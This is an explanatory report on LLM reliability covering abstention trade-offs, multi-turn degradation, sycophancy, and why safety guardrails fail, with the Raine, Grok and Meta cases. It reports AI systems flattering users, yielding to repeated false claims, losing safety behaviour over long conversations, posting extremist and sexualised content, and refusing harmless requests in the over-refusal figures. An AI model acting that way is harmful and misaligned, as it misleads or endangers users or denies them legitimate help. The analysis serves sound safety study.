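A second model can catch some of the errors that a model makes consistently, known as self-consistent errors, because it may not make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the internal states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The best checker had ten times as many parameters as the model it was checking, so checking an answer could take more compute than generating it. The 9.6 per cent figure comes from a single pair of older models. Two models that read the same false web page may also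 both accept it.

Calling a second model only when the first abstains uses less compute. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem from the most cautious model to progressively bolder ones until one answered. This method answered 90 per cent of the problems correctly, close to the result of a majority vote over 16 samples, with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. However, the last model in the chain had no penalty for errors and almost always answered, so nearly all of the remaining 10 per cent were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

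A person can check sources that neither model has seen, but is much slower. HalluHard's human checkers took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking the 13 claims in an average Google overview would take over an hour. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries will contain hallucinations and tries to make checking easier by showing the reviewer which claims lack support and which facts the summary omits. These aids help only people who check, and Singha Roy and colleagues note that users increasingly treat research reports as a substitute for reading the sources.

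### Choosing between coverage and error

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. If C answers are correct and W are wrong out of N questions, then

coverage = (C + W) / N

error among answers = W / (C + W)

Neither figure is enough on its own. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting GPT-5 mini to abstain on questions about obscure facts. The table converts some of the results into outcomes per 100 questions.

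| Method | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Withhold answers with low stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |

Moving from the plain question to the confidence threshold avoids 34 wrong answers and loses 7 correct ones. If abstaining does no harm, this is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Moving from the threshold to the plain instruction avoids another 12 wrong answers but loses another 15 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is at least about 1.3 times the benefit.

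Operators who let a model answer only when its stated confidence passes a threshold need to test that threshold on their own users' questions, because the confidence scores alone don't show where to set it. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information each question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 hardly changed the results, but at 0.9 the share of questions answered fell to 88 per cent. Wrong answers then made up 8.9 per cent of all questions, compared with 13.1 per cent for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The method takes three model calls per question, and Şenol classes about two thirds of the abstentions as lost value.

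Mohamadi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how much harm wrong answers and abstentions do in each use, and how much effort checking takes. The developer of a general model rarely knows this, so whoever deploys the model should usually make the choice.

A search engine loses little by withholding a summary, because users still get the ordinary links. In the 2026 audit, Google showed overviews for 46 per cent of hobby and leisure searches but only 7.5 per cent of political ones, under rules it does not publish. Google has to set the default because it cannot ask every user how much harm an error would do. It should publish error rates by topic so that outsiders can judge that choice.

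In a clinic, the clinicians responsible for patients should set the confidence threshold separately for each task. Şenol compares abstention to a doctor referring a case to a specialist, and a wrong dose can do far more harm than a referral. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent confident. But a penalty of 20 was enough to make their puzzle-solving model stop answering, so a clinic that required 99 per cent confidence might get no answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* sets the more realistic goal of reducing risk through several layers of safeguards, including refusal when the approved sources contain no evidence.

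When a customer-service chatbot abstains, it passes the customer to an employee, which costs the company money. A wrong answer about a refund may cost only the customer. The company knows its own policies and staffing, so it is the natural one to set coverage, but it will set it too high unless it also pays for the chatbot's mistakes. The confidence threshold can be low for low-stakes questions such as opening hours, but anything that commits the company or the customer to a payment should go to a person unless the answer comes directly from a current policy or account record.

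## How answers change with wording, length and setting

A model may do worse with customers than it did in testing, because customers word their requests differently, supply details one at a time and sometimes insist on things that are false. Any of these can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if the model's average test score is high. A company that chooses a model by its test score, or sets a confidence threshold from a trial, assumes that the model will do as well with customers as it did in the test.

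### Accuracy, consistency and predictable failure

Suppose two customer-service agents, A and B, each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. Agent A always handles refunds correctly and always fails on exchanges, which make up a fifth of the requests. Agent B fails at random on a fifth of every kind of request. The company can leave refunds to A and send exchanges to an employee, but it has to check everything B does.

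Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that tell such agents apart. One is *consistency*, which is how far repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

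Another measure, *predictability*, combines calibration and discrimination. Agent B could still be useful if it reported low confidence on the requests it got wrong, because the company would then know which ones to check.

### Eight attempts and a hundred steps

If a model does a task correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it succeeds in all of eight attempts is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of k attempts, while pass@k requires only one success. With eight independent attempts, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, pass^8 is about 43 per cent and pass@8 is above 99.99 per cent, so a developer can describe the same model in two very different ways.

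The same multiplication applies to a long task. If an agent has to get a hundred steps right and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Both calculations assume that failures are independent and equally likely on every attempt, but real failures cluster, as false claims do. A model that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90 per cent, but all eight attempts succeed on 90 per cent of its tasks. Most models fall between these cases, so with a 90 per cent average, all eight attempts should succeed on at least 43 per cent of tasks, provided that repeated attempts at the same task are independent.

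The hundred-step figure also holds only if every error ruins the task. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the failure rate per step falls to 0.5 per cent and the task succeeds 61 per cent of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the task succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A coding agent that runs tests after each change has a chance to make such repairs, but an agent that has already sent a payment may not. An error that stays in the conversation can also lead to more errors later.

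### The same question in other words

Kim and colleagues found that some rewording corrected most of the errors two small models made. Larger models are usually less sensitive to wording. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) rewrote 600 instructions as lists of short points containing the same information. The 15 models they tested kept 95.1 per cent of their original scores on average, but three of the smaller ones kept only 86 to 92 per cent.

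Rewording does more damage when software uses the question to search for documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) rewrote 750 questions, each requiring facts from several documents, as lists of conversational clues. BM25, a search method that matches words, found 45.6 per cent of the supporting passages with the original questions and 18.6 per cent with the clues. Answer scores fell by 11.7 points out of 100. Three methods that first had a language model pick out names or keywords lost less than 3 points. A company can therefore make its product less sensitive to wording without changing the model that writes the answers.

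A few words of framing can also affect a model's answer. In a 2025 test on 13,000 questions, all 24 models systematically mishandled false beliefs that the user introduced with "I believe that", according to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*.

Translation changes a prompt's wording more than paraphrasing does. Rabanser and colleagues include translation in their definition of robustness to prompts, but they tested only paraphrases. Laban and colleagues' tasks and Handa and Azad's questions come from English-language benchmarks, so their results don't show how much accuracy a company's product would lose in Polish or Swahili.

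### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and colleagues simulated this by cutting each instruction into pieces. One of their problems concerns Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting follow in later messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours instead of the correct five.

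Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the model could make several attempts. The researchers ran each instruction ten times for each model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested.

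| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, and the average loss was 39 per cent of the original score. The middle column shows that rewording explains little of this loss. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

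Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues defined a model's *aptitude* as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. On average, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The model could often do the task, but a user could not tell whether they were getting a good run or a bad one.

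Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received all its instructions at once. When the instructions came in pieces, its unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8 points, because a tiny difference early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

The researchers traced the failures to the models offering complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, then relying on their own wrong answers, and giving too much weight to the first and last messages. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better, possibly because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

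Repeating the user's information helped, but less than giving it all at the start. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at the start and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. It scored 65.3 when every message repeated the earlier ones, and 76.6 when a final message restated everything. A user whose conversation has gone wrong is therefore probably better off starting a new one with all the details in the first message.

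In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis, arguing that the model misinterprets what the user wants but its underlying ability is intact. This fits the small fall in aptitude. They also report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Their explanation suggests that developers should work on how models interpret incomplete requests.

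### The same tests on newer models

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues reran Laban and colleagues' experiment with five models, including two recent ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when instructions arrived in pieces.

| Model | Loss of score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
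| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Luna's loss can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the set-up changed. In the new experiment, Li and colleagues used a temperature of zero, for instance, and limited the length of replies. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and its average loss was about 28 points in the first (calculated from its task scores) and 19 in the second. Luna lost about 30 per cent less than GPT-4o in the new experiment, so the effect has shrunk in at least one current model but is still large. Li and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so their main results do not show whether the gap between good and bad runs has shrunk too.

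They also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on calling software functions but fell by 13 on writing code. Longer filler had the same effect as short filler, so the improvement did not come simply from shortening the conversation.

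Some of those failures might have become successes on any rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential changes to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Still, the results suggest that a product should not delete all of the model's earlier replies from a conversation, because some of them help.

Retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Handa and Azad's experiment, scores fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent, across ten models and seven retrieval methods when the clues arrived one at a time and each search used all the clues so far. The gap between good and bad runs widened from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while the good runs lost only 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled, which its average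 score doesn't show.

Other tests gave mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions may simply be harder, and the test lacks the comparison Laban and colleagues made, in which the model receives the same information in a single message. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can still use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states on 76 of 100 items, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models deteriorated more.

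A long text can also change the opinions a model expresses, even when no one argues with it. Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, according to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). Safety rules can also weaken over long conversations.

### A hundred false statements, up to fifty times

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how language models respond when a user keeps repeating something untrue. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and put them to seven models, repeating some statements up to 50 times in one conversation.

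Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but had accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences it went back and forth, for example rejecting a claim, accepting it and then rejecting it again. The researchers call this *reverberation*.

The seven models differed greatly. Under repetition, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements 12.3 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 0.08 per cent. All seven did worse on obscure topics. The University of Arizona's announcement, Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Four of the models corrected all of their errors when shown the answers again in new conversations, so the earlier conversation, rather than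 a loss of the relevant facts, had evidently caused those errors.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have since replaced the other six models, so the rates do not show how often a current model would give in. The difference between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that developers had already made a lot of progress. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the same characteristics remain unfixed after three years of work. None of the seven models was immune, which supports him, but a rate of 0.08 per cent is a much smaller problem than one of 12.3 per cent. The experiment is most useful as a test to repeat on each new model, especially with obscure claims.

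### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A user can influence an answer by repeating a claim or, more subtly, by expressing an opinion or asking as if something were already settled. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, a researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), asked ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in the film *Good Will Hunting*. There is no such scene, but the chatbot described one in detail, as he recounts in Stuff (2026).

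His group then asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each model produced true and false statements, judged whether they were true, and answered again after a nudge from the user. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, some models "caved really badly" and none was fully consistent with its earlier judgements. Because the models had already judged the statements, the test can show whether a model gave in to the user or never had the right answer.

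Sycophancy of this kind is a failure of robustness, and training can make it worse, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. After monitoring the model over the weekend, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

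OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. These included better use of memory and newer data. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

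Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on those ratings even if its answers have become less honest. The trial was also too early to show how repeated flattery affects people. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

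OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some new models before general release. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

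Outside researchers could have missed the problem too. They usually test models through the API, an interface for programmers, whereas most people use a chat product with its own standing instructions and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each to see whether the models encouraged or resisted delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Without such a comparison, a good API result is only indirect evidence of how the chat product behaves.

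### Whether newer models are steadier

Developers can reasonably reply that much of this evidence concerns models they have already replaced. Luna's performance drops less than GPT-4o's when instructions come in pieces, and even in the Arizona study, which tested old models, the newer ones resisted false statements far better than GPT-3.5. If models keep improving, inconsistency may disappear along with other errors.

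Rabanser and colleagues tested that expectation on agents using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

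Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of the instructions, made its tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

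Results on some individual measures were more favourable. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats but were more sensitive to paraphrases, where the newest models improved only modestly. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and some of the most recent models did worse.

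Despite these results, users could be meeting fewer failures than they did two years ago, because consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues measure it, can fall when a model improves. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time goes from a consistency of 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to newer models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those models ran with their default settings. Small differences between models also mean little, because one benchmark had only 26 tasks and the researchers tested a single way of building the agent for each benchmark.

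The evidence partly supports the developers' reply. Newer models fail less often, and some resist pressure and rewording better, but success on one attempt still doesn't guarantee success on the next. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a model needs depends on how much it does unsupervised. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work. If the same agent issues refunds with nobody checking, its unpredictable failures affect customers directly.

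## Why safety guardrails fail in ordinary use

The airline agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests had the company's rules in their instructions and still sometimes broke them. Any guardrail that consists only of training or instructions can fail this way, because it makes harmful output less likely but doesn't rule it out. Developers therefore combine several guardrails, so that one can stop what another lets through.

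### The layers and their blind spots

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three layers of safety guardrails: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run outside it, and later detection of misuse. A full chat product usually has five layers.

| Layer | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation in the model's input | Requests unlike those in training, and anything the user leaves out |
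| Operator instructions | A fixed text that goes into every conversation | Situations that the operator did not foresee |
| Filters on requests and answers | The text or image, sometimes with earlier messages | Harm that no single message reveals |
| Age and account measures | Stated or estimated age, and past activity | Users whose age the company gets wrong, and people who open a new account |
| Human review | Cases that automatic systems pass on | Everything those systems did not flag |

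Trained refusals are part of the model, so every product that uses the model has them. Operator instructions are much quicker to change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely addressed this by rewriting the instructions on its own site, claude.ai, and left the retraining for later models. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 writes its own instructions, so it does not automatically get the fix.

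A filter is usually a separate classifier that scores a message for content such as violence or self-harm and blocks it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

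OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, including on romantic role-play and dangerous challenges. If the prediction is wrong, a child gets the adult limits or an adult gets the stricter ones.

Account bans and human review can both work as designed and still not prevent harm. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's systems flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. OpenAI closed the account, but its owner opened another. In February 2026, she allegedly killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the attack. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled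 them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company also tries to ban a user's other accounts and detect new ones, which evidently did not work here.

Adding layers helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If a model answers 1 per cent of harmful requests and a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, the two together should let through

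0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 request in 2,000. But this assumes that the filter is as good on the answers that got past the model as on any others. An ambiguous request that looks harmless to one classifier tends to look harmless to the next. If the filter misses half of the answers that the model should have refused to give, the rate is 1 in 200.

### Brittleness

A safeguard is *brittle* if it holds for one form of a request and fails for another with the same meaning. Suppose people commonly word a harmful request in a hundred ways and a model refuses 99 of them. A tester who tries one wording at random will almost certainly record a refusal. If a thousand people each use a wording at random, about ten will get the harmful answer.

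Ordinary users vary the form of their requests without meaning to. They write in their own language, misspell words, or approach a subject slowly over several days. OpenAI's hardest tests on self-harm and violence imitate this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can.

Learned refusals are brittle partly because post-training only makes refusals likely on harmful examples and unlikely on harmless ones, without giving the model an explicit rule for refusing. Many internal patterns would fit those examples equally well. One might depend on the harm itself, and another on vocabulary or tone that usually accompanies it. These two patterns give different results only on unfamiliar requests. A model that has learned the second will answer a dangerous question phrased mildly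 and refuse an innocent one phrased in alarming words, so brittleness and over-refusal can have the same cause.

Training also rewards the model both for helping and for refusing to do harm, and these goals can conflict. Most requests clearly call for one or the other, but on a borderline request, a small change in wording can change whether the model complies. A long conversation may have the same effect, because every earlier message affects the prediction of the next token, and a long run of agreeable replies makes another one more likely. Sycophancy also makes the model more likely to comply.

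People who try hard enough can still defeat safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer systems took its experts hours instead of minutes. Most of the cases below needed much less effort, or none.

### Long conversations and the Raine case

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" but did not name Adam.

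OpenAI said in the statement that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. This admission is about ChatGPT in general and does not extend to Adam's conversations. People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, so the safeguards can weaken for the users who most need them. This problem is separate from the loss of ability that Laban and colleagues found when instructions arrive in pieces.

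A teenager began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege in a lawsuit that it gave him detailed suicide instructions and encouraged him to act on them. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that openly takes the family's side, reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. Of these flags, 181 had a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. If these figures are right, the filter detected the danger even at a strict threshold, and the failure was in how the product responded. The suit alleges that OpenAI had the technology to cut off such conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material.

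OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company, in its November 2025 answer to the suit, blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product. OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also said that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that he had sought help from people around him who ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

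Orlins also reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. The referrals do not contradict the allegations, since by OpenAI's account a model can make the right referral early in a conversation and give a forbidden answer later. The argument from the terms of service is weaker as a point about safety, because a ban on discussing suicide prevents nothing unless the product enforces it, and a person in crisis is unlikely to read the terms.

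No public account of the case mentions a verdict. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with similar suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, including the Raines', and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Product liability law, which sets stricter standards, would not apply to a service.

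OpenAI has changed its safeguards since Adam's death. On the company's own tests, the share of suicide-related replies that met its standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent with an update to GPT-5, and the model was over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates for risks that emerge over time. GPT-6 Astra can also receive a "safety context", which gathers warning signs from separate conversations. This addresses risks that a filter misses when it judges each message alone.

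One of the newer suits concerns a death after the GPT-5 update but before the later changes. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. No court has yet tested these claims. Even if they are true, one case cannot show whether such failures have become rarer.

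### Grok's posts and pictures

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was a change to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The change had reintroduced old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people, so some of its replies to extremist posts were extremist too.

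According to xAI, the model's parameters had not changed, but new operator instructions were enough to override whatever refusals it had learned. The same instructions go into every conversation, so any edit to them affects all users at once. This is useful for emergency repairs but dangerous when an edit is untested.

In the second case, users of X asked Grok in late December 2025 and January 2026 to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group classified the pictures.

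Many of these users asked directly for what they wanted, so the failure came from a guardrail that was missing, not working or far too weak, rather than from brittleness. X first limited Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the pictures, and those who did were easier to identify, but the tool would still produce the same images. In mid-January, as regulators in several countries began to act, X said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, a restriction it could have imposed before release.

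### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, according to Reuters. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

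If a Meta chatbot flirts with a child because Meta's rules allow it, the fault is in the rules, not in the guardrails that enforce them. The training, filters and reviewers may all have worked exactly as Meta specified, and a test that compares the chatbot's answers with those rules would pass the conversation.

This distinction affects the remedy, even though it makes no difference to the child and the rules are themselves part of the safety system. A developer can repair a brittle refusal with better training or another filter, but only the people who approve a permissive rule can change it. Better training on a bad rule would make the chatbot follow it more consistently.

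If Meta's wider policies already forbade such conversations, as the spokesman said, then the document contradicted them and nobody with the power to approve it noticed. Testing the chatbot against the document could not have revealed this management failure.

A looser policy would also raise the main safety score in OpenAI's Astra card even if every answer stayed the same, because that score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow. Orlins makes a related charge about the Raine case, that OpenAI dropped self-harm from a list of forbidden content two months before Adam's death. If that is accurate, OpenAI's rules may have permitted some of the model's later behaviour.

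### Refusing too much and too little

A developer can make a model safer by having it refuse more requests, but it may then also refuse people with legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is fatal or a novelist writing a murder scene. System cards therefore usually report two scores. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* calls them "not_unsafe", the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policies, and "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless requests that the model answers. An automatic grader assigns both scores.

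OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The company's results on biology are more mixed. The table gives percentages for the models alone, without the product's filters. "Dual-use" requests seek knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
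|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Dual-use: safe response | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: no over-refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

Astra beats GPT-5.5 on all three rows. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives far fewer unsafe responses but refuses twice as many harmless requests (2.2 per cent against 1.1). GPT-5.6 Sol refuses far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but gives slightly more unsafe responses. OpenAI's general claim may still hold across all subjects, but in biology the company gave up some helpfulness for safety.

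The number of needless refusals for each unsafe answer avoided depends on how common harmful requests are. In 100,000 biology requests like those in the test, with 100 severe and the rest harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol would answer about 6 of the severe ones unsafely, and Astra would answer fewer than one. Astra would also refuse about 2,200 harmless requests, compared with Sol's 1,100. That is about 200 more needless refusals for each unsafe answer avoided, which is well justified if the answer would help someone make a weapon but not if it would merely be rude.

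SecureBio, an outside group that works on biological risks, tested Astra together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. OpenAI's own test showed a trade-off in the same direction. Astra's refusal score was much lower than the 99.8 per cent in OpenAI's test, probably in part because SecureBio chose which requests deserved refusal, while OpenAI's test applies OpenAI's policies.

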